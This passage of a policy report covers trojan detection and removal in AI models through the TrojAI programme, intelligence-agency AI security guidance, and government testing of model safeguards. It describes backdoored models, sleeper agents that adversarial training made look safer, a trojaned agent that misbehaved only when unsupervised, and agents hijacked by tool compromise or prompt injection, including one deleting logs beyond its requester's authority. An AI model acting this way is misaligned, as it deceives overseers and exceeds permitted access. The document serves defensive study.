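The teams developed two main ways of finding trojans. The quicker one, weight analysis, looks for traces in the weights and never runs the suspect model on any input:

1. Collect many models of the same kind, some clean and some trojaned.
2. For each layer of each model, calculate summary figures such as the largest weight, the average, the spread, and the singular values, which describe the layer's overall structure.
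3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the clean models from the trojaned ones by these figures.
4. Calculate the same figures for the suspect model and give them to the classifier.

A method from the University of California, San Diego shows why a trojan might leave a trace. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each possible answer. A universal trojan has to produce the same answer for any picture that carries the trigger, so the row for that answer tends to have unusually large positive weights.

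Suppose the rows for four answers add up to 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 4.8. Dixon's Q test divides the gap between the suspected outlier and its nearest value by the whole range, which here gives 2.7/2.9 = 0.93. With four values, the test flags the model at the 95% level if the result is above about 0.83, as it is here. This works only when the trigger affects every class of picture. A trojan that only turns stop signs into speed limit signs may distort its row much less.

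The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) used the general method in seven rounds. ICSI achieved an AUC of 0.95 or higher in five of them, which covered malware detectors, language tasks and simulated agents. In six of the seven rounds, its software checked all the models in under an hour.

Another version gave a linear classifier up to 1,000 of the most informative individual weights instead of the summary figures. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on the September 2022 image classifiers. It worked best when the evaluators had made their models by retraining a public one, because the team could subtract the public model's weights and examine only the changes. Without the subtraction, its AUC in one language round fell from 0.97 to 0.90.

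Weight analysis did badly in the object detection round of February 2023. ICSI scored 0.75, and the linear method scored no more than 0.56, barely better than guessing. The linear method had scored 0.96 in the object detection round six months earlier. According to Reese and colleagues, the earlier round used a single dataset and two model designs, which favoured classifiers trained on example models, while the later one mixed several datasets and designs.

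Detection accuracy also fell as models grew in ICSI's experiments, probably because a large model has many spare weights and the attacker can spread the trojan thinly among them. ICSI warned that the comparison was imperfect because larger models also give the classifier more figures to learn from, so it needs more examples.

Those examples are a serious obstacle for an agency, which would have to make a collection of clean and trojaned models that resemble the one it wants to check. Few agencies would do that to check one purchase, because training the models takes so long. NIST's simpler image models each took 5 to 10 hours to train on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, the 288 training models in the September 2022 round would take about 1,400 to 2,900 hours.

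An attacker who knows the method can also adjust the weights to look normal. Even when the method works, it gives only a probability, so an agency that rejected a supplier's model would have no trigger to show the supplier.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to recover the trigger itself. The classic version, Neural Cleanse, starts from the idea that a trojan is a shortcut. Making a clean model read every sign as a speed limit sign should require changing a lot of each picture, whereas a trojaned model may need only a small square. The method therefore looks for the smallest change that sends all inputs to one answer, t:

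min over m, d of Σₓ L(f((1 − m)x + md), t) + λ|m|

Here x is a clean picture, f is the suspect model and d is the pattern that might be the trigger. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern. L is the loss, which is low when the model answers t, and the sum covers a set of clean pictures. The last term is the size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask.

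The search starts with a random mask and pattern and changes them step by step along the gradient. An evasion attack changes a picture in much the same way, but here one pattern has to work on all the pictures. The defender repeats the search for every possible answer and compares the masks.

Suppose a classifier recognizes five signs, and the smallest masks that make it output each one cover 410, 395, 430, 28 and 402 pixels. The fourth mask is far smaller than the others, so the model probably has a trojan that makes it output the fourth sign. The defender can then add the recovered pattern to new pictures and see how often the model gives that answer. A pattern that works on new pictures is much better evidence of a trojan than a statistical oddity in the weights.

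Repeating the search for each possible answer takes most of the time. K-Arm, a method from the team at Purdue University, tries each answer briefly and then spends most of its time on those whose masks are shrinking fastest. The team reported that this cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier methods. K-Arm keeps some randomness in its choices because the right answer's mask can shrink slowly at first. In one TrojAI model, the real target's mask was still larger than many others after several rounds.

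Object detectors are harder to scan for backdoors because they evaluate many boxes in each picture, and the trigger might affect any of them. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per model, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN cut the time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the boxes that responded most strongly early in the search.

Searching for triggers in text requires an additional technique, because the search works by making small changes and one word can't be gradually changed into another. Purdue's PICCOLO represents an unknown word as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, then adjusts these probabilities until a few words stand out. It checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of these likely words, so it doesn't have to recover the exact trigger phrase. Its AUC was about 0.9 on 3,839 models.

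In a few rounds the two approaches can be compared directly. The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

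The final report's summary describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, but these scores only partly support that. Trigger inversion did far better in the varied object detection round, but weight analysis did better on the September 2022 images, and neither did well on botnet traffic. Results also varied greatly between teams. In the February 2021 image round, SRI International scored 0.93 with trigger inversion and Indiana University scored 0.61.

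The report also uses the term "trigger inversion" loosely, listing perfect scores for it on simulated agents and language models. But SRI's method for agents, by its own description, does not explicitly invert triggers, and the two methods that scored 1.00 on language models do not search for a mask and pattern. The evidence that the method in the formula works on very large models is therefore weaker than the summary suggests.

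The formula penalises large masks, so the method tends to miss a colour filter that covers the whole image. Teams later built versions that search the model's internal features instead of the image's pixels. Several triggers for the same answer can confuse the search, and an attacker can prepare for it. Members of the programme designed GRASP, which trains a trojan to evade gradient-based searches without making the trojan less effective.

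### Natural trojans and false alarms

Trigger inversion sometimes finds a small, reliable trigger in a model that nobody has attacked. Models pick up shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker who discovers one can use it much like a planted trigger. TrojAI researchers called these unplanted triggers natural trojans.

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. The evaluators tried to reduce them by making the clean models as accurate and as resistant to evasion attacks as they reasonably could. This made the test fairer but probably also easier, since many models in ordinary use have not been prepared this way.

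The Purdue team's Ex-Ray tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes a model read a speed limit sign as a stop sign. The patch might be a planted trigger, or it might work only because it contains a lot of red, as stop signs do. Ex-Ray works out which internal features normally distinguish the two signs, then checks whether the patch acts through the same features. If it does, Ex-Ray treats the patch as a natural trigger. The team reported that Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41% and of another by 25%.

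An agency investigating sabotage needs to know whether someone planted the trigger, but an agency about to put the model in a drone has reason to worry either way, because an enemy can also exploit a trigger that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues therefore suggest that some of these methods can help find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

False alarms matter far more outside the contest, where trojans are presumably rare. Nobody knows how rare, but suppose 1 model in 1,000 has one. Take a detector that catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and run it on 100,000 models:

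| | Trojaned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,990 |
| Passed | 10 | 89,910 |

Only 90 of the 10,080 flagged models, about 0.9%, have a trojan. In a TrojAI round, where half the models had trojans, 90% of the models flagged by the same detector would have had one. The AUC would be the same in both cases, so a good leaderboard score does not show that an alarm is worth acting on.

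A pass is more useful, because only 10 of the 89,920 models that pass have a trojan. That is about 1 in 9,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 among all the models tested. An agency choosing among many free models could discard the flagged ones. If it had paid for a custom model and that model was flagged, it would need a second test.

A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms to 7.5%, and a third to about 42%, if their mistakes were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a strong natural trojan could fool all three. One team in the programme proposed a better combination, using weight analysis to screen models with little computation and then trigger inversion to look for an actual trigger in the suspicious ones.

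### Detectors that did not transfer

A detector also has to work on models its designers didn't have in mind, and TrojAI's often failed to. NIST tested detectors from three image classification rounds on models from the other rounds. All three rounds involved recognising signs, so the differences between them were fairly mild. One team's detector did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. SRI's February 2021 detectors did well in their own round but not on the earlier two. The team that included Purdue did best, and some of its later detectors kept good or reasonable scores on the older rounds.

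Applying detection methods to a different type of data was even harder. Teams could adapt a general idea such as trigger inversion from images to text, but this took a lot of work. An agency that buys many kinds of models may therefore need a separate detector for each.

At least one detector was an exception. SRI built it for simulated agents that had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Because a trojaned agent may show no aversion to lava, the detector measured how an agent's choices respond to small changes in what the agent sees. Without retuning, it scored 0.98 on a second set of agents, which faced randomly placed lava, but this task was close to the first and the same evaluators had designed both.

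NIST also tried to identify the conditions in which detectors work. For the February 2021 image round, it estimated that the settings it could vary allowed about 900 million different models, but it had results for only about 300. The analysis suggested that less accurate trojaned models were harder to detect. The effect of the amount of poisoned training data is unclear, because according to one passage more of it made detection harder, while the conclusion lists models with less of it as the difficult ones. The results are too sparse to predict whether a detector will work on a particular model that an agency buys.

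### Removing a trojan

An agency that finds a trojan in an expensive model would usually prefer to repair it. Government and industry both wanted this, so in 2024 the evaluators added rounds in which teams received models and had to make them safe. NIST scored the results by "fidelity":

fidelity = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀ × A₁/A₀

S₀ and S₁ are the trigger's success rates before and after treatment, and A₀ and A₁ are the model's accuracy before and after. Suppose the treatment cuts the trigger's success rate from 95% to 19% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%. It has removed 80% of the trigger's success and kept 90% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.72. An attacker could still use the trigger about one time in five, even though that fidelity looks respectable.

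A backdoor is easiest to remove when the defender has already recovered the trigger. The defender can then add the trigger to ordinary examples and retrain the model to classify them correctly. In one experiment on language classifiers, the Purdue team used this method to cut the trigger's success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

Other methods are meant to remove a trojan without finding it. Selective amnesia retrains the model on randomly labelled data until it loses both its ability to do its task and the trojan, then retrains it for the task on a small set of correctly labelled examples. Pruning removes neurons that seem to serve only the trojan. Some defences leave the model as it is and filter its inputs, for example by blurring pictures to smudge a sharp-edged trigger.

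SRI had the best reported result on images. Its software compares the model's internal activity on a new picture with that on 300 reference pictures, and corrects it if it looks wrong. The fidelity was 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both figures), against 0.52 for simple pruning. However, SRI had trained the software on 288 similar sign classifiers, half of them trojaned, and on pictures with the triggers on them, which a real attacker would not supply.

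Results were much worse for language models. In a leaderboard snapshot for the October 2024 round, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. Even that score overstates the entry's success, because clean models receive full marks for trigger removal. The averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so a tool that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43.

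Another entry cut the triggers' success rate to 40%, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. No team in that round removed most of the trojan without ruining the model.

The owner can measure success only on triggers that someone knows about, so even a good result leaves doubt. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. They also cite research on "sleeper agents", which are language models trained to misbehave on a cue. Adversarial training sometimes taught these models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made them look safer in tests although they were no safer.

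### Language models

The final report's summary calls large language models a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are far too many possible text inputs to search and a trigger no longer has to be a particular word. In research by Grimes and colleagues, for instance, the trigger could be a whole topic, such as computer science, and the hidden behaviour could be a willingness to answer harmful requests.

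Two methods got perfect scores in TrojAI's first language model round, in April 2024. One was BAIT, which a Purdue team published in 2025. BAIT looks for the text that the attacker wants the model to produce, rather than for the trigger.

Suppose an attacker trains a model to respond to a secret phrase with "Michael! He is the best!" This training also makes the model tend to complete the sentence once it has produced the first word, even without the secret phrase. BAIT gives the model ordinary prompts, starts the answer with each word or word fragment in the vocabulary in turn, and measures how probable the model's continuation is. A continuation that remains highly probable across prompts is likely to be the attacker's text. This method avoids searching through all possible inputs.

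The Purdue team tested BAIT on 125 language models and reported an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. Three of the models were closed models from OpenAI, so an agency might be able to use BAIT on a commercial model without its weights. SRI's method also looked for memorised text, by measuring how much more likely the rest of a passage becomes when the model is given its start.

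These results show that "obsolete" is too strong for trojans with a fixed output. But NIST's hidden test set had only 12 models, and the evaluators later admitted that the trojans were very easy to detect. A trojaned model given the word "mercury" would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer".

The evaluators then made harder models. When triggered, these answered the question correctly and then advertised an invented product, writing a new advertisement to suit each question. BAIT's reasoning depends on a fixed sequence of words, so it offers no guarantee against a trojan like this, or against one that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways.

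Some newer defences monitor the model while it runs. PeerGuard, from 2025, has several AI agents check one another's reasoning, because a trojaned agent may jump to an answer that its stated reasons don't support. This could catch a trojan that no scan of the weights would find, but a trojan could also behave normally while it is monitored. In one proof of concept, a trojaned agent acted maliciously only if it judged that no person was supervising it. Reese and colleagues conclude that defences for language models lag behind attacks. That seems right for trojans with flexible triggers or outputs, which a capable intelligence service would also be most likely to plant.

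### Lessons and impact

Reese and colleagues mainly conclude that no single safeguard is enough. They advise organisations to check where their data and models came from, filter inputs, secure the computers that hold the weights, and monitor models in use. They also recommend that a dedicated red team or a certification body test models before critical use. Detectors have a smaller role in this approach than IARPA envisioned in 2019. The error rates justify that, since a scan can lower the odds that a model contains a trojan but can't certify that it is clean.

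The programme has been credited with turning trojans from an academic curiosity into a recognised national security concern. That is hard to verify, because interest in AI security was growing quickly anyway. A more concrete claim is that TrojAI's datasets have become a standard in AI safety research. The public release of thousands of labelled models was useful because most university groups could not have afforded to train them. NIST has also released models that it left out of the contest, though the Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* warns that users should not consider them high quality.

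The public leaderboard compared teams on the same hidden models and exposed failures that a company's or university's own tests might have missed. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that they had hoped more outside researchers would take part. Slow feedback may have been one reason participation fell short, since an entrant with a faulty container had to upload it, wait for NIST's system to run it, and then wait again for the error log.

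For government users, the most practical product may be the detectors. NIST required official entries to follow a common format that lets others retrain them on a new set of models, so an agency could in principle reuse them without the original team. The agency would still have to supply the clean and trojaned example models.

Companies have much the same supply problem as the agencies, because they also build on public datasets and other people's models. For them, the report's advice means paying for more security testing against an attack that nobody has yet seen in the wild. Without real cases, neither companies nor agencies can tell how well the detectors would work against an attacker trying to avoid them.

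## Security guidance and threat intelligence from spy agencies

IARPA's researchers had to make their own trojaned models because they had no real ones to study. A signals intelligence agency may have better evidence. A company can look for attacks in its own logs, but it usually can't tell who is behind them, what the same people are doing to other companies, or what they plan to try next. An agency that reads the attackers' messages may learn all of this, sometimes before an attack begins.

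The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (May 2026), lists the threat information that the NSA might share with AI companies. The list includes signs that a foreign state has broken into a developer's network or tampered with its training data, attempts to copy a model's abilities, and foreign use of American models for hacking, propaganda or weapons design. It also includes reports from companies and researchers.

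### From a secret report to a warning

Intelligence reports are classified mainly to protect the way the agency got the information. Before the NSA can warn a company, its analysts have to write a version of the report that leaves out how the information was obtained. One method is to draw a "tear line" across the report and repeat the useful facts below it in a form that can be shared with readers who aren't cleared for the full report. The agency can also brief company employees who hold security clearances, or put the most sensitive details in a classified annex.

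Suppose the NSA intercepts messages in which a foreign intelligence officer tells a contractor to poison a public dataset. The dataset is a list of web addresses, and the contractor plans to buy three expired domains on the list and change the pictures stored there. The information might then reach defenders like this:

| Detail | Secret report | Private warning | Public advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
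| The officer's name and exact words | Yes | No | No |
| How the NSA got the messages | Yes | No | No |
| The country responsible | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| The three domains | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| The method of attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company that receives the private warning can block the three domains the same day. Readers of the public advisory may learn only that attackers can buy expired domains and that developers should check downloaded files against a record of the originals. Academic researchers have published the same advice, so readers can't tell whether intercepted communications or a journal article prompted the advisory.

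Even the private warning has drawbacks. The company doesn't know the source, so it can't judge how reliable the warning is or whether the contractor has other domains in mind. The NSA also risks exposing its source, because if every American developer blocks the same three domains on the same afternoon, the contractor may guess that someone is reading his messages.

The public record has few examples of this process. In 2023, The Washington Times reported that General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, said the agency and private analysts had stopped known Chinese government hackers from breaching part of the US defence industry in 2022. His account supports the claim that the NSA's knowledge of foreign attackers can help companies. However, he did not describe the incident as an attack on an AI system, and he had an interest in reporting a success.

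### The NSA's AI Security Center

Nakasone gave that example on September 28, 2023, when he announced the AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. Breaking Defense's *NSA chief announces new AI Security Center* traces the decision to create the center to a study the NSA had just finished. The study found that adversaries were moving quickly to exploit weaknesses in American and allied AI systems, and that the agency needed to concentrate on AI security. The NSA does not appear to have published the study, so outsiders can't tell whether "moving quickly" meant that foreign states had attacked such systems or were only developing ways to do so.

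The Center brought together the agency's existing work on AI security. Nakasone wanted it to draw on foreign intelligence and to develop best practices, evaluation methods and ways to assess risk. He also wanted to stop foreign states from stealing American AI. A year later his successor, General Timothy Haugh, described two similar priorities in the U.S. Department of Defense's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*: protecting companies' intellectual property and defending models so that people use them properly.

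The NSA put the Center inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defence companies. Nakasone's reason was that AI security is mainly a cybersecurity problem. DefenseScoop's *NSA opening AI Security Center* notes that the Collaboration Center is an unclassified facility outside the NSA's gates. Software company engineers can presumably go there more easily than to the agency's main buildings.

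The NSA says on its web page that it knows adversaries are using and testing tools against AI systems, but it doesn't identify an adversary, a tool or an incident. The statement might be based on excellent intelligence, but readers can't verify it from the page.

### What Congress told the Center to do

The U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) gave the Center a legal basis. Section 6504 defines counter-AI as techniques to extract information about an AI system's behaviour or characteristics, or to learn how to manipulate it, "in order to subvert" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or an adjacent one.

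This definition depends on purpose, so if a customer and a spy sent a model the same thousand questions, only the spy would be practising counter-AI. The words "adjacent system" matter especially for language models, because an attacker may hijack an email assistant to reach the mailbox it is connected to.

The law requires the Center to develop guidance to prevent or mitigate counter-AI techniques and to promote secure use of AI among defence companies and the managers of national security systems. The director may add "such other functions" as he considers appropriate. He may also close the Center three years after the law took effect, if he sends Congress his reasons at least six months in advance.

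The act omits a research test bed that an earlier Senate version included. Under that version, the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), the Center would have given university and company researchers subsidised access to commercial models in a secure environment, with the developers' consent. The NSA could have restricted what the researchers published only to protect classified or proprietary information. Congress also left out the Senate version's requirement that the Center coordinate with NIST's AI Safety Institute.

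The test bed would have been useful to researchers like those who worked on GARD and TrojAI. They mostly studied models they had built or downloaded, whereas the models governments most want to protect are closed.

The Senate committee tried again in its 2026 bill, which would add a test bed that also allows testing before a model's release. The drafters seem to have reused the old text without updating it, since the bill still directs the NSA to use computing resources provided under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The test bed will remain a proposal unless Congress enacts that section.

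Since December 2025, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) has required the Center to develop guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The NSA must identify weaknesses that a state could use for theft or sabotage, and the parts of the supply chain that would help a hostile state catch up or compromise a system. The section sets no deadline.

The law requires the NSA director to publish this guidance, but the public may not see it. He may issue it at classified or unclassified levels and share it with whichever agencies, companies and researchers he thinks appropriate. A secret version makes sense because a detailed list of weak points in American AI development would help the states that the guidance is meant to keep out. But secrecy also means that outsiders may never know whether the NSA has done what Congress asked.

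### The joint guidance

The Center mostly publishes guidance written with other agencies. NSA (2023) announced the first major document, on developing AI securely, with Britain's NCSC and the American cybersecurity agency CISA. The other partners included agencies from Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States and Britain.

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is for organisations that run models someone else built, and NSA intended it mainly for defence companies and the owners of national security systems. Agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand worked on it, according to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). Its main concerns are theft of the weights, tampering with the model and break-ins to the computers around it. The agencies advise operators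 to check a model before using it, keep its weights in isolated storage, restrict access and watch for unusual behaviour.

The next document, from May 2025, covers poisoned data, insecure data supply chains and drift, in which the data a model receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data. Drift can be mistaken for an attack because both lower the model's accuracy. The agencies recommend keeping records of where data came from and using digital signatures to show whether anyone has changed it.

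If an attacker changes a picture after a trusted supplier has signed the dataset, the signature will no longer match and the developer will notice. But the signature will still match if the attacker poisoned the picture before the supplier signed, so developers also have to examine the data itself, which is much harder when a dataset contains billions of items.

In December 2025 the NSA and its partners released guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines. An AI error there can injure people whether or not an attacker caused it, so the agencies are as concerned with safe failure as with attackers. They want a person to remain responsible for decisions and the equipment to have a way to run safely when the AI fails.

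### Agents

The most specific of these documents covers AI agents, which are systems where a language model uses software tools to carry out a task with little supervision. NSA (2026) announced the document on April 30, 2026. The cybersecurity arm of the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, was the lead author.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) explains how an attacker could exploit an agent's permissions. In one scenario, an organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and can then change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its usual job, so nobody notices for some time.

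Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, because someone with little authority gets a more trusted program to act for them. In another scenario, which involves no hacking, an employee outside the IT department asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the employee doesn't.

The agencies advise organisations to give each agent only the access it needs. They also warn against checking permissions only once, when the agent starts. In the firewall example, checking the employee's own permissions at the time of the request would have stopped the deletion.

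The guidance also covers prompt injection, poisoned data, stolen credentials and attacks that overload an agent with work. It warns that agents tend to pick tools with persuasive descriptions, so an attacker might get an agent to use a malicious tool by describing it well.

The agencies therefore recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. This would rule out some current uses, since the same document says that agents already support critical missions in defence and infrastructure. Either many of the organisations running those missions are ignoring the advice, or the agencies expect them to make exceptions.

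None of these five documents appears to describe a real attack on an AI system by a named state. The scenarios about agents are invented. They are useful for training staff, but they don't show which attacks foreign intelligence services actually use, something a spy agency should know better than anyone else.

### Britain's NCSC

Britain's NCSC has contributed to the joint documents and also written its own guidance. Its machine learning principles, first published in 2022, cover a system from design to retirement. One principle is to limit what an attacker can learn about a model. Someone who knows a model's design and training data can build a better substitute and use it to practise attacks that may also work on the original. However, this secrecy also keeps out researchers who might find and report flaws.

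In December 2025 the NCSC argued that the usual comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection is misleading. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which sends the database command and the user's text separately so that the database treats the text only as data.

Developers can prevent SQL injection by separating instructions from data, but nobody has an equivalent for language models, which receive both through a single channel. Developers can mark an email as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but the marks are also text, so they make an attack less likely to work without ruling it out. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

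The practical advice is therefore to limit the damage a hijacked model can do. For example, while an assistant is reading an outsider's email, it should have no more power than the outsider. It could summarise the message but not search the user's files or send anything. This restriction works even against an injection that nobody has seen before, because ordinary software outside the model enforces it. It also makes the assistant less useful, since many people want one that can read a message and then act on it.

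If newer models resist most known injections, the remaining risk may be acceptable for a shopping assistant. It is harder to justify for a government system, because a hostile state can keep trying new wordings until one works. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who sends 3,000 messages has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

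Britain also pays for research through the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024 with £8.22 million of initial public funding. Its partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute and the universities of Oxford and Belfast. Some of these partners read secret reports on real attackers, so they could help academics choose problems that matter to those attackers. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happens, because academics can publish a paper without mentioning the intelligence that led them to its topic.

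### NSPM-11 and NSPM-12

In the United States, two presidential memoranda from June 2026 turned some of this advice into orders. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security. It mainly directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also has several provisions on protecting AI.

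The memorandum defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems "from design through deployment". The definition covers the whole technology stack, including chips, data centres, training data, models and applications. The memorandum also defines AI incident response as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from a loss of data or performance, whether or not the loss was deliberate.

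Covering accidents as well as attacks is sensible because when a drone's image recogniser starts missing vehicles, its operators may not know for days whether the cause is an adversarial pattern or a dirty lens. They need a procedure that works for both. The memorandum's public text defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again. The term may appear in the classified annex that the memorandum orders, or the definition may be left over from an earlier draft.

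The main orders on security have these deadlines, counting from June 5:

| What the agencies must produce | Deadline in 2026 | Provision for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Classified annex on sensitive issues | September 3 | None |
| Policy on AI in national security systems | September 3 | None stated |
| Partnerships with willing companies | October 3 | None stated |
| Joint strategy on AI risk and assurance, with baseline security practices | October 3 | After review by White House officials |
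| Standard methods for testing AI | October 3 | After review, where appropriate |

The public record does not show which of these the agencies delivered on time. Both the strategy and the testing methods must be reviewed before publication, so a late release would not prove that the agencies missed the deadline. The public also cannot tell whether the annex was finished in August, or finished at all.

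The partnerships would involve the NSA's AI Security Center, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the head of national intelligence. They are meant to help companies protect their most advanced AI, including from malicious distillation. The memorandum says they "may include" shared threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, help with vetting employees, and research that companies can't do alone. None of these is compulsory, so the agencies could comply by helping a few companies vet employees, without sharing any threat intelligence.

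NSPM-11 also orders the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on threatening foreign AI, and orders the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies. This could eventually give the Center more to tell companies, depending on how much of the new reporting analysts can release.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that neither an enemy nor a company can disable or materially alter a military AI system without the government's approval. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, connect this requirement to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using its model for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

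Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government is right to demand assurance because it depends on technology it can't build itself. But he warns that a standard is only as good as the means of checking it. The results of GARD and TrojAI support that warning. A contract can require a robust model, but nobody has a test that proves a large model is robust or free of trojans.

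Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the memorandum's language suggests, and doubts that people will trust this administration to carry it out. He also asks what the country gains by losing access to a leading developer. Losing that access affects defence as well as procurement, because the NSA can't easily run joint exercises with a company that another part of the government is trying to exclude. But the memorandum lets agencies grant waivers of up to a year when they would otherwise have to end a contract, and it lists sharing threat intelligence as a possible reason.

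The White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), on the security of national security systems in general, a week later. It mentions AI only in a reference to the first memorandum, but it gives the NSA much more power over AI in those systems than the joint guidance does. As "National Manager" for the systems, the NSA's director can issue an emergency directive requiring the agency that owns a system to take any lawful action to protect it, even if a contractor runs it.

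The director can issue a directive before any attack, based on intelligence that an adversary is able and intends to target the systems. If the NSA learned that a foreign service had planted a trojan in a model used by several agencies, it could order them to disconnect the model that day. It would not need to publish its evidence or persuade each agency separately. The directive would not cover private hospitals or power companies using the same model, so they would have to rely on a warning.

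### Is the guidance too general?

Much of the joint guidance would have been familiar to a security engineer ten years ago. Restricting access, encrypting data, keeping logs and checking suppliers are good advice for almost any computer system, so a critic could fairly question whether several spy agencies were needed to write the guidance.

One argument for general security guidance is that many AI systems need ordinary security most. In their document on agents, the agencies argue that organisations should treat AI security as part of cybersecurity and build on their existing controls. An attacker who can steal an employee's password doesn't need to compute an adversarial pattern. General advice also lasts longer than a list of current jailbreaks, because a rule that limits an agent's access would still help against new ones.

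Public guidance can be more specific than this without revealing secrets, as the NCSC showed with its argument about prompt injection. The agency explained a particular weakness, why the familiar remedy fails, and what developers should do instead, none of which depends on intercepted messages.

The agencies may instead give the specifics to companies privately. This is plausible because the laws and memoranda allow classified guidance and encourage intelligence sharing. Yet the Senate committee's bill suggests that the private channels were still limited in May 2026. It would set up a three-year pilot programme to find out whether sharing intelligence with AI companies is feasible and advisable, and would require the NSA to write procedures for removing sensitive details from reports. Congress would have less reason to order a trial if a large, well-organised system already existed, although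 a small or informal one might exist.

The pilot would also leave many defenders out. A company could join only if it supplied AI or essential infrastructure to the intelligence agencies or the Pentagon. A developer that had lost its government contracts would not qualify, even if its models were widely used, and neither would a university whose dataset much of the industry relied on. Participants could use the intelligence only against malicious foreign activity and would need permission to share it outside the programme.

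Private channels don't fully explain why the public documents lack real cases of attacks on AI, because the same agencies regularly name attackers in other areas of cybersecurity. The NSA, for example, has publicly warned users of the Zimbra email system about a phishing campaign with Russian state support. The agencies can evidently describe a state's operation without revealing how they learned of it. They may have less to report about AI, which would mean that the threat is smaller than officials imply. Or they may think that their sources on it are unusually easy to lose, which would mean that companies outside the private channels are preparing for attacks without details that the agencies know but can't disclose.

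## Government tests of commercial models' safeguards

Civilian test institutes attack particular models and tell the developers what they found, whereas the spy agencies' joint guidance named no models that anyone had attacked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Its American counterpart, CAISI, does similar work and also compares Chinese models with American ones.

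The institutes mainly test safeguards, which stop users from getting dangerous help that a model could otherwise give. OpenAI and Anthropic both use several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and separate programs called classifiers scan requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Other software looks for suspicious patterns afterwards, and the company can ban an account that keeps making harmful requests. A real attacker faces all of these layers at once, but a tester can also attack them one at a time.

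### The steps of a test

Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a closed model, so tests of these models begin with voluntary agreements. The US institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST announced that the institute would work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. In May 2026, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

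The developer decides how much of the system the testers may see. For tests on biological weapons, AISI's team includes people who know how to attack models and biosecurity specialists who can judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon or only sounds as if it would. The testers mostly look for universal jailbreaks, since an attacker can reuse one at every stage of a long project.

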